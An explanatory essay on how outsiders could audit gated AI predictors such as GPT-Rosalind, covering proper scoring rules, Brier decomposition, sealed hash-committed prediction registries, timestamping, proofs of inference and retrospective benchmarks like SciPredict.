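# Auditing a restricted AI predictor with predictions registered in advance

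## Calibration, scoring rules and models the public cannot use

Some AI models that make scientific predictions are gated. Only approved users may query them, and their weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour, are not public. A gated model's custodian is the organisation that holds it and decides who may use it. Suppose a custodian announces that its predictor is reliable, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the experiments it gives a 70% chance of success succeed. If the model were open, a sceptic could check this by asking it a few hundred questions and counting how often the predicted outcomes occurred. With a gated model, the sceptic has to rely on the custodian's word, and perhaps that of approved users, who need the custodian's goodwill to keep their access.

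### GPT-Rosalind and Scientist AI

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's gated family of models for research in biology and drug discovery, has real customers. OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026 and at first limited access to qualified business customers in the United States, citing the risk of biological misuse (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in June, in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document for an updated version of the model. Advanced biology is dual-use because knowledge that helps a laboratory design a medicine can also help someone else design a weapon. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. It rated the model's biological and chemical capability "High", below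 the top level of "Critical". It made vetting users its primary safeguard and did not add automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI therefore could not give every doubter access without weakening that safeguard.

An organisation that wants access must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has the governance to prevent misuse, and can keep the model inside a secure environment. OpenAI's *Request access* form, in a version from the preview period, also requires a designated person accountable for safety and a government ID check for the applicant. OpenAI has widened access several times since the launch. On 29 May, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended it to vetted biodefence developers and US government partners. Tech Times reported in *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) that OpenAI opened the preview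 to eligible organisations worldwide in June. The preview ended on 11 September, and in October OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered sponsored access to eligible academic laboratories.

Access to the model is still restricted. OpenAI's current terms, in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, set up two tiers. Discovery covers everyday scientific work with an older model and stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology, and only a limited set of organisations in that tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Both tiers allow only internal work by authorised staff, and customers may not give outsiders access through their own products or services. So a university laboratory that has the model cannot lend it to a sceptical statistician elsewhere in the university. The statistician could apply for access, but a plan to check the model's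 probabilities does not obviously fit the criteria, which concern biomedical benefit and biodefence.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scores 63.2% on Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can link a change in a laboratory protocol to its experimental outcome. The general-purpose GPT-5.5 scores 55.8%. The test data are proprietary, which keeps the answers out of the public text on which models train, but outsiders cannot rerun the model or the test. The score measures how good the answers are, so a laboratory given a 90% chance that a certain protein will bind cannot tell from the score how reliable that probability is.

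GPT-Rosalind mostly produces text, and a user who wants a probability has to ask for one. The nonprofit LawZero proposes a "Scientist AI" whose main output is probabilities. The design is non-agentic, meaning that its central component should model the world without choosing outputs to bring anything about. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on a given day in 2030, and gets the probability that it is true. The system gives no prediction if it estimates that answering would add too much risk of harm. LawZero's case for the system's safety rests on its honesty. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they accept that an honest predictor can be mistaken because of thin data, bad starting assumptions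 or limited computing power. Their argument also does not cover deliberate misuse by people. The custodian of a working Scientist AI would therefore have the same reason as OpenAI to restrict access, and the public would still have reason to want someone to check its probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the things it puts at 70% happen. Calibration is easy to achieve and of little use alone. Suppose that one in ten of the proteins a laboratory designs will bind to its target. This is the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes" outcomes in a set of questions. A model that gives every design a 10% chance of binding is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the laboratory choose which designs to make.

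What the laboratory is after is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. This can exist without calibration. A model that gave 60% to every design that binds and 40% to every design that fails would sort the designs perfectly, yet its numbers would be far off, since all of its 60% cases succeed and none of its 40% cases do. Poor calibration of this sort is the easier fault to live with. Anyone who has seen enough of the model's record can read "60%" as "yes" and carry on. The model that always answers 10% offers nothing to correct. (An outsider who has never seen a record cannot make the correction either, which is part of what a gate costs the public.)

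An attempt to improve calibration can also sharply reduce discrimination. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined an experiment on image classifiers that Gupta and Ramdas had published in 2022. They had adjusted the classifiers' probabilities by histogram binning, which sorts the stated probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the frequency observed in its bin. One variant came out best on their measure of calibration. Resin confirmed its low calibration error but found that, on a set of small photographs in 100 categories, averaged over seven classifiers, discrimination fell by more than four fifths and the share of photographs classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Gupta and Ramdas had not looked at accuracy or at any overall score. If a custodian publishes only a calibration figure, the public cannot tell whether the same thing has happened to its model.

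### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and a good one reflects both calibration and discrimination. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *y*)² over all the predictions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, one who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −log *p* if the event happened and −log(1 − *p*) if it did not. Lower is again better, though some authors drop the minus sign, which makes higher scores better.

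Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. John McCarthy stated the general property clearly in 1956. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

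For the Brier score the proof takes two lines of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and states *p*. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term, *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 and states 0.9 expects a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21.

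Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the score is the absolute difference between *p* and *y* instead of its square, the expected score is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*). For *q* = 0.7 this falls as *p* rises, so a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. Counting correct calls does not work either. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains that this measure depends only on which side of one half a probability lies on, so 51% and 99% earn the same score.

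Even a strictly proper rule depends on a correct record of what happened. The people who settle questions, determining each outcome by a rule fixed in advance, make mistakes. If they get 2% of outcomes wrong, an event with a true probability of 99% is recorded as happening only about 97% of the time, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating about 97%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that with a constant rate of wrong outcomes, a forecaster can get a better log score by keeping its probabilities away from the extremes than by stating the true ones.

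### What a Brier score is made of

A Brier score alone does not show whether a predictor is overconfident or just uninformative. In 1973 Murphy split it into three parts that do. The usual names, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, also uses, are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Reliability" is a confusing name for a quantity that is best at zero, and plainer words give:

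Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

An auditor can compute the parts by sorting the predictions into groups by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the base rate of the whole set. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions and equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate.

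Suppose a predictor forecasts 100 events. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to 50 of them, of which 40 happen, and 0.2 to the other 50, of which 10 happen. Half of the events happen, so the base rate is 0.5.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Observed frequency | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
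| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.005 | 0.09 |

Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165. The predictor is somewhat overconfident in its 90% forecasts, which should have been 80%, but correcting this would improve the score only to 0.160. Nearly all of the remaining gap to a perfect score comes from limited discrimination, since the predictor gave the same 90% to the ten favourites that failed as to the forty that succeeded.

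An auditor has to read the terms together, because the discrimination term squares its gaps and so doesn't reflect their direction. A predictor that gave 0.2 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.8 to events that happen 20% of the time would have the same discrimination of 0.09. But its calibration error would be 0.36 and its Brier score 0.52, about twice as bad as guessing 50% every time.

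Because of the uncertainty term, comparing Brier scores across sets of questions with different base rates can mislead. If only 5% of the answers are yes, a forecaster can score 0.0475 by stating 5% every time, without knowing anything about any particular question. A score of 0.05 on those questions is therefore not evidence of skill, even though it is much lower than 0.165. A custodian's Brier score means little unless the reader also knows the base rate of the questions.

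Siegert constructs an example in which a mostly sound forecaster fails this comparison. Events have a true probability of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster states the correct probability at the five lower levels but states 100% when the true probability is 55%, which is the case for a sixth of the questions. The calibration error is about 0.034 and the discrimination is about 0.029, so the forecaster would have done better to state the overall average of 30% every time.

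*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that strictly proper scores in general split in the same way as the Brier score, including for questions with more than two possible answers.

### Confident misses

The Brier score and the log score differ most in how heavily they penalize confident predictions that turn out wrong. The following figures are for an event that did not happen, and the log scores use natural logarithms.

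| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a miss at 99.99% confidence barely more than a miss at 99%. Under the log score, the penalty at 99.99% is twice the penalty at 99%, and the penalty at 100% is infinite, so no number of later successes can bring the average back down. The forecaster in Siegert's example, who claims certainty but is wrong 45% of the time, would have an infinite log score after the first miss.

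An infinite score is awkward to publish, so people who use the rule in practice limit it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) moves any stated probability closer than one in a million to 0 or 1 back to that distance, which caps the penalty at about 13.8. An honest statement still scores at least as well on average as any other. But *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that the score is no longer proper if the probability given to the actual outcome has a floor of one in a thousand. A forecaster who believes 99.95% gets the same penalty for a miss whether it states 99.95% or 100%, but a slightly better score for a hit at 100%, so it gains by overstating its belief.

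The choice of rule can also decide which of two predictors looks better. Say 97 of 100 questions turn out "yes", and one predictor gives 99.99% to all of them while another gives 80%. Lower scores are better on both rules, so the bold predictor does better on the Brier score (0.030 to 0.058) and worse on the log score (0.276 to 0.265). Both rankings are valid. The cautious predictor is too low by 17 percentage points, while the bold one puts the chance of failure at one in ten thousand when it is three in a hundred. For someone who handles dangerous material, the bold predictor's error is far worse. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The rules are guaranteed to agree only that the forecaster with the true probabilities comes first.

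Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice of scoring rule matters in training as well. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared language models trained on yes-or-no questions about past news events, each with one of five strictly proper rules as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and discrimination, while the model trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. A custodian free to choose the measure afterwards could therefore often find one that suited its model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends computing at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score, and for an audit it would be wise to commit to all three before the outcomes are known.

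### When the outcome becomes known

Every calculation so far needs pairs of stated probabilities and outcomes. The source of these pairs does not affect the arithmetic, but it greatly affects how far an outsider can trust the result. A retrospective test uses outcomes that already exist when the model makes its prediction, even if the model has not seen them. OpenAI's test of GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences was retrospective because the experimental results already existed. A prospective test uses outcomes that nobody knows when the model makes its prediction.

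A retrospective test can be finished in an afternoon, but its answers already exist and can leak. An answer may be in the model's training text, a search tool may find it, or the person who picks the questions may know it and pick accordingly. A prospective test has no answer to leak, provided that somebody records the prediction beforehand in a form that nobody can alter later, but the result can take years to arrive. Some laboratory assays give a result within days, but OpenAI estimates that it usually takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from discovering a drug target to regulatory approval in the United States.

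People who want a check on gated models can draw different conclusions from this. Some favour a registry, a dated record of predictions in which nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. The custodian would enter each prediction before the outcome is known, with its content hidden until later, and anyone could score the predictions once the questions had settled. Defenders of retrospective testing reply that well-guarded existing results give far more data, far sooner, and on questions that the custodian did not choose. Others would rather have vetted examiners query the model directly, put awkward questions to it and look for faults that no list of past predictions would reveal.

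## The case for a public record of sealed predictions

Under a registry, the custodian states the probabilities, but the outcomes come from experiments and events it does not control. An outsider who has both can compute a Brier score in a spreadsheet without querying the model. The weights stay on the custodian's computers, and a company like OpenAI could take part without loosening the vetting that is its main safeguard.

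Many supporters favour prospective tests mainly because there are no answers to leak. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a public contest in which AI agents forecast events traded on Polymarket, a prediction market. Besides leaked answers, they criticise most tests for leaving the record with a central organiser, who can publish the good results and suppress the rest. They think this problem is worse because a verified record has direct commercial value. A company that sells a drug-discovery model has the same control over its test results and the same commercial reason to publish only the good ones.

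Asking for predictions about experiments that nobody has done protects against leaks better than keeping existing answers secret, because there are no results to leak. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten research questions in mathematics and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The authors knew the answers, so the test relied on their discretion and lost its protection once they published them.

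The case is strongest when an unconnected laboratory runs the experiment without knowing what the model predicted. It is weaker if the custodian or one of its customers runs the experiment, since they might influence the result.

Predictions should be sealed instead of posted openly, partly because they can affect the results they predict. A laboratory that reads that its experiment has a 4% chance of success may give up after one failed attempt, which would help make the prediction come true. Drug companies also don't want rivals to see which targets a model favours. And some predictions from a restricted biology model would be the kind of information the restrictions are meant to contain.

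### Writing the question

"This protein will bind to its target" is too vague to settle, because proteins bind with every degree of strength and laboratories measure binding in several ways. A usable question names the laboratory, the method, the threshold and the deadline, and it covers what happens if the experiment breaks down. A complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
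| Question | Does design 17 bind its target with a dissociation constant below 100 nanomolar? (Lower means tighter binding.) |
| Settlement rule | Median of three measurements at a named contract laboratory; void if the protein cannot be produced |
| Deadline | 30 June 2027 |
| Model | Version name and a fingerprint of the weights |
| Prompt | The full text given to the model |
| Probability | 0.70 |
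| Random number | 256 secret bits |

Researchers who preregister studies already write down their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that hosts public registrations of research plans, offers a template for registering predictions that follow from a theory. The template grew out of political science, but most of it would suit an AI predictor. Registrants explain how they will measure each variable, handle missing data and score accuracy. The suggested accuracy measures include the Brier score and log score, and registrants who use more than one measure name one as primary.

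Under the template's instructions, registrants should make predictions for as many as possible of the cases that the theory covers, within stated dates and places, so that they cannot pick the easy ones. They may revise a predicted outcome only if the conditions behind it change. If the conditions turn out different from those registered, the case counts neither for nor against the theory. A registry could treat experiments the same way. If a prediction assumed an assay at 37°C and the laboratory ran it at 25°C, the prediction would not count. Registrants also disclose any influence they have over the variables, which for a custodian would include paying for the experiment.

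The template also encourages registrants to set a baseline. To test whether a theory predicts elections better than AI does, for example, they would register the forecasts of chosen language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, alongside the theory's. With a gated model, the AI is the predictor under test, and good baselines would be the base rate, a panel of specialists and a model that anyone can use. Registrants need to seal these forecasts at the same time as the gated model's, since a panel that answers six months later may have read the relevant papers in between.

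### Sealing the answer

Once the entry is complete, the custodian keeps the file and publishes its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a very different one.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data marketplaces, gives a standard definition with two main operations. "Commit" takes a secret message and produces a public commitment, along with the random number used to make it. "Open" takes the message and the random number and checks that they match the commitment. A good scheme is *hiding*, so the public cannot work out the message from the commitment, and *binding*, so the custodian cannot open the commitment to a different message.

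*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that in a hash-based scheme, the random number provides hiding and the hash function's collision resistance provides binding. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A custodian who wanted the option of claiming either 10% or 90% later would need two such files, and finding them would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts for SHA-256.

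Without the random number, a rival could work out the sealed prediction. If the question, the prompt and the model version are public, only the probability is unknown, and a probability in whole percents has just 101 possible values. A laptop could hash all 101 versions of the entry and find the match in well under a second. More decimal places hardly help. Foresight Arena records probabilities in hundredths of a percent, which still gives only 10,001 values. Its agents therefore add a secret 32-byte random number before hashing, which the rival would also have to guess, out of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. The custodian has to store this number carefully, because it can't open its own prediction without it.

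A proposal called hashmarks uses hashes to test whether AI models have dangerous knowledge without publishing that knowledge, and it shows why the number must be secret. Experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor keeps the questions on which enough experts independently gave the same answer, and publishes them with the hashes. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and look for a match, but a reader who doesn't know the answer learns little.

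Each hashmark mixes the question into the answer before hashing. This stops attackers from preparing one table of hashes for every question, but it adds no secrecy, since test-takers must be able to repeat the calculation. To hinder guessing, the proposal uses a deliberately slow hash function that can take about a minute per attempt on one processor core. That may protect an obscure answer, such as the name of a chemical, but not a probability given as a whole percentage, because all 101 possible values can be tried in less than two hours. The proposal acknowledges that yes-or-no answers are trivial to attack. Hashmarks also don't prevent a developer from lying about its model's results, and no laboratory appears to have adopted them for routine testing. Sealing predictions in a registry is easier, because only the custodian needs to open the seal and the random number can stay secret until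 then.

### Dates and logs

A hash on the custodian's own website does not establish when the custodian made the prediction, since the custodian can edit the page. A project's own version history is not enough either. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its evaluation plans with SHA-256 hashes and tags in git, a version-control system, and set up an automatic check that recomputes the hashes at every change. These measures reveal later edits to a plan, but git takes its dates from the user's computer, so a sceptic would want someone else to confirm the date.

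A timestamping authority can date a sealed prediction without seeing it. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, the authority receives a hash of the file, attaches the time and signs the result. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a randomized experiment, used this method for its study plan. As a second safeguard, it used three servers of OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. The paper reports its registered hypothesis as "not supported", using the label fixed in the plan.

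A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain time. If a prediction is timestamped 1 March, the laboratory may still have finished the experiment on 20 February and told the custodian the result. The same study partly addressed this problem, because its timestamps came before the random draw that decided which treatment each case received. Similarly, a registry could have the custodian seal predictions for 500 proteins before someone randomly draws the 200 that the laboratory will test. To cheat, the custodian would have to secretly test far more proteins than the registry used.

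The entries then go into an append-only log, where anyone can add entries and any change to existing ones can be detected. Such logs use a structure called a Merkle tree. For a batch of eight sealed predictions, the custodian hashes them in pairs to get four hashes, pairs those to get two, and combines the two into one, called the root. Changing, removing or reordering any prediction would change the root, so this 64-digit hash commits the custodian to the entire batch. To prove that one prediction belongs to the batch, the custodian supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the reader recomputes the path up to the root. This takes three hashes for a batch of eight and only ten for a batch of a thousand.

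Readers can't tell from the root alone how many predictions it covers. The custodian should publish that number with the root and get a timestamp for both, so that a reader who receives 900 opened predictions from a batch of 1,000 knows that 100 are missing. Each prediction also needs its own random number. If the whole batch shared one, opening the first prediction would reveal it, and readers could then check guesses about the rest.

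In Foresight Arena's simpler scheme, an agent puts all its probabilities for a round into one file with one random number, so it has to open all of them or none. The agent can't choose which predictions from a round to reveal, but the scheme only works if they can all be opened at the same time. In a scientific registry, one prediction may settle next week and another in 2031. A tree lets the custodian open the first while the second stays sealed.

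The log's operator could still show different people different versions. Operators of public logs for website security certificates address this by regularly signing the tree's root and size, and they can prove that each new tree contains the old one unchanged. If independent witnesses keep copies of the signed roots, a second version of the log will not match them.

### Settling, revealing and scoring

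When the deadline passes, someone other than the custodian should apply the settlement rule, preferably before the reveal. Suppose the three measurements are 60, 98 and 130 nanomolar, and the laboratory doubts the first. The median of 98 counts as a yes, but without the first measurement there may be no clear answer. A judge who doesn't know whether the model's prediction was 10% or 90% has no reason to favor either outcome.

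The custodian then publishes the entry with its random number. Readers hash it, check that the hashes match, follow the path to the root and compare the timestamp with the date of the experiment. They can also score the revealed entries, including subsets that a custodian's summary might leave out, such as all predictions above 95%.

A custodian might refuse to open an embarrassing entry. A pseudonymous developer, George, has built a web app that removes this choice. Users set a reveal date when they seal a claim, and the server publishes the claim automatically on that date. Users cannot delete claims, because otherwise they could make many similar ones and keep only those that came true. However, the server holds both the encrypted claims and the means to decrypt them, and George acknowledges being able to read claims early. A custodian of dangerous predictions would probably not accept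 one person having that access, though it might accept a key split among several institutions.

After the reveal, the public knows what the custodian predicted and the latest date on which it could have made the prediction, but no hash can show whether the custodian sealed other predictions elsewhere. Sealing a prediction also does not ensure that the question was worth asking. A custodian could seal a thousand predictions that well-known drugs will work as they always have, and earn an excellent Brier score because the base rate is extreme.

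### Tying a prediction to a model

A hash does not show where a probability came from. The custodian could seal forecasts from hired biologists, or from a stronger unreleased model, under the name of the model it sells. Even an honest record can mix up versions of a model. OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-Rosalind since April, and a score that combined their forecasts would not describe any one version.

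The easiest remedy is to put a hash of the weights in each entry. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) suggests hashing a large model layer by layer and combining the results in a Merkle tree. The hash commits the custodian to a particular file, but it doesn't prove that the file produced the forecast. An examiner who later gets access to the weights can confirm that they match the hash, then rerun some of the revealed prompts to see whether the probabilities are similar. Approved users could do a rougher form of this check, as long as the custodian still offers that version of the model.

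Attested hardware gives stronger evidence. Some chips can use a built-in key to sign a statement identifying the software they are running. In Sharif's scheme, such a statement ties a separate signing key to a model with a known weight hash. That key then signs every answer, along with the time and hashes of the prompt, the answer and the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes attested hardware as fast, but its users have to trust the chip maker and the protected software. Sharif wrote in March that no production system tied individual answers to a model version and its training data in this way. The scheme was an individual draft for the internet's main standards body, due to expire on 2 October unless renewed.

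A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly while keeping chosen inputs hidden, so no one has to trust the hardware. The custodian commits to the model's weights once, then supplies a proof with each forecast that those weights produced this answer from this prompt. Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (November 2025) cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, assuming a separate proof for every token (a word or part of a word). Newer systems prove a whole answer at once, and the time required has fallen sharply.

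*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for a thousand forecasts of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64. But Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that they would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system is meant for open models.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does hide them. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one further token after a 1,024-token prompt, using a Llama 4 model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Solberg's throughput figure suggests that proving takes about nine seconds per prompt in batches of 24. A forecast may need only one token, since a whole percentage can fit into a single token, but a model that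 reasons at length before answering would exceed the 1,024 tokens. The company Attestable has reported a faster system, which Xia and colleagues list at 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable called these alpha results, with a limit of 16,000 tokens for now.

All three systems prove a version of the model that does at least part of its arithmetic in whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the hardware and with what else the computer is processing. This conversion changes some of the model's outputs. Solberg found that Sable's version and the original agreed on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. Even a perfect proof would therefore show how well the converted model forecasts, not the one customers use, unless the custodian serves the converted model to everybody.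 Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, is trying to prove answers from commercial services without converting the model. The largest full timing so far is 450 seconds, for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the newest version of FlashProve-Next keeps the weights secret is still unproven.

Weight hashes and attested hardware seem like the sensible choice for a first registry. Proofs could be added later for the most important forecasts, and their cost is no longer the main obstacle.

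### Existing tools and precedents

The Pre-Registered ML Manifest (PRML) is a ready-made format for part of this work. It fixes the terms of a machine-learning test before the test runs. The user fills in nine fields, including the measure, the threshold, a hash of the test data and the party making the claim. According to its documentation, falsify, the program that implements PRML, converts these fields into a standard sequence of bytes and hashes it, so trivial differences in layout don't change the hash. A public registry can add an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in Rekor, an append-only log. Users who choose the sealed option publish only the hash and the timestamps. If someone later lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, the program reports "TAMPERED".

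PRML seals the pass mark for a test, not a list of forecasts. A custodian could use it by sealing its predictions in a file, entering that file's hash as the test data and setting a maximum Brier score. One of PRML's templates sets the maximum at 0.25, which a forecaster can meet by answering 50% every time, so the custodian would need a lower maximum. Someone would also have to check the reported score, because PRML does not verify results. Öztürk acknowledges in *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* that users don't have to publish every claim they register.

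There is some evidence that AI testing needs a tool like this. Öztürk, PRML's author, read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and found a recoverable rule for telling good results from bad in only three. There is less evidence of demand. In May, PRML's developers publicly predicted that at least three outside contributors would join within 14 days, and none did. As of mid-November, nobody outside the project had written an independent implementation. Öztürk reported on the funding site Manifund in August that the project had no outside funding and no completed paid pilot. One assurance firm told Öztürk that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which Öztürk called the strongest objection so far. The project will go into maintenance mode if it has not won a paying user or a comparable commitment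 by 1 February 2027.

Foresight Arena is closer to a forecasting registry, and its software is already running, but it covers events on a prediction market and is open to any agent. The paper so far reports simulated results, and live ones are planned for a later revision.

No laboratory or institute appears to run a registry of sealed scientific predictions for a gated model. The nearest precedent is in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The company could not describe most of the software flaws the model had found, because attackers might have used them before anyone fixed them. So in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs, which would let Anthropic show later that it already had them. They promised to release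 each document once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Until then, they note, the hashes don't prove what is in the files, which "could be empty".

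## The case for testing on results that already exist

Nobody could score the first prediction in a new registry until an experiment finished, but retrospective tests use results that already exist. Once somebody has written the questions, software can put them to a model and score thousands of answers in a day. The result of a ten-year drug trial can be used as quickly as that of an overnight assay. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, generated more than 30,000 questions from public records of research, such as which of four papers drew the most citations or which award a paper won. The models ran on a computer with no internet connection and could use only evidence from before a cutoff date.

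A retrospective test can also put the same questions to every model, including models released after the test was written. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) compared forecasting systems and found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. If two predictors have records on different questions, the one with the better score may just have had easier questions. A registry can give the same questions only to models that exist before the results are known.

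An auditor who sees something odd can also reword the question, remove the multiple-choice options or add background information, and see how the answers change.

### SciPredict

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to laboratory science. Experts turned papers into 405 questions, half from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. Every paper first appeared after 31 March 2025, which the team assumed was later than the models' training data. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its outcome. In one, researchers cut a gap in rats' Achilles tendons and filled it with a gel, with or without an added peptide. The model must predict the difference between the two groups' tissue scores after eight weeks, and any answer from 4 to 6 points counts as right.

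The project cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search so that models could not look up the paper. They asked 15 models each question three times, which produced more than 18,000 answers in the basic condition alone. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their specialisms.

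The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and the experts got about 20%. The table shows the experts and three of the stronger models, without any added background information.

| | Multiple choice | Answer in words | Number | All questions | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 26.5% | 22.1% | 8.9% | 20.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 25.3% | 4.4 |
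| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.8% | 17.3% | 12.5% | 20.6% | 3.6 |

Strict marking explains some of these low figures. A written answer counts as right only if it meets every item on a checklist. For an experiment on fear in mice, the checklist has seven items, and someone with an independent 80% chance on each would get all seven 21% of the time. In the multiple-choice questions, reviewers made sure the wrong options were plausible, and the experts did about as well as someone guessing blindly among four options. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how predictable experiments are in general.

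Sehwag and colleagues also asked experts and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. When experts chose the lowest rating, they were right about 5% of the time, and when they chose the highest, about 80%. Since their overall accuracy was 20%, they can't have given the highest rating to more than about a fifth of the questions. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were little better as a guide to accuracy. Yet the models did better on the questions that experts had rated as predictable, so some questions were easier, but the models' ratings failed to identify which.

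These ratings are not probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score from them. The models' failure was closer to poor discrimination than to poor calibration, because their ratings did not distinguish their good answers from their bad ones. A laboratory would want to know this about a gated predictor before relying on it, and a registry that had to wait for 405 new experiments might take years to reveal it.

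The scores are for models that are now about a year old. In April the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SciPredict*, still listed only the 15 models from the paper, with Gemini 3 Pro first. In October the front page of Scale Labs ranked GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 on many other tests but did not feature SciPredict. Nobody appears to have published a score for a current model. Progress on other tests is weak evidence of progress on SciPredict, because SciPredict scores correlated at only 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions. Current models may do much better and may also judge their own answers better.

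### Dyno's RNA sequences

OpenAI's test of GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, used RNA sequences that had never been published. *Dyno Therapeutics*, an online note about the company, describes what appears to be the same task, which Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The participant receives a small set of measurements of how well certain sequences function and builds a model from them, then predicts the function of the sequences in a test set and designs new sequences to function as well as possible. According to the note, 57 leading people in the field have taken the test since 2018.

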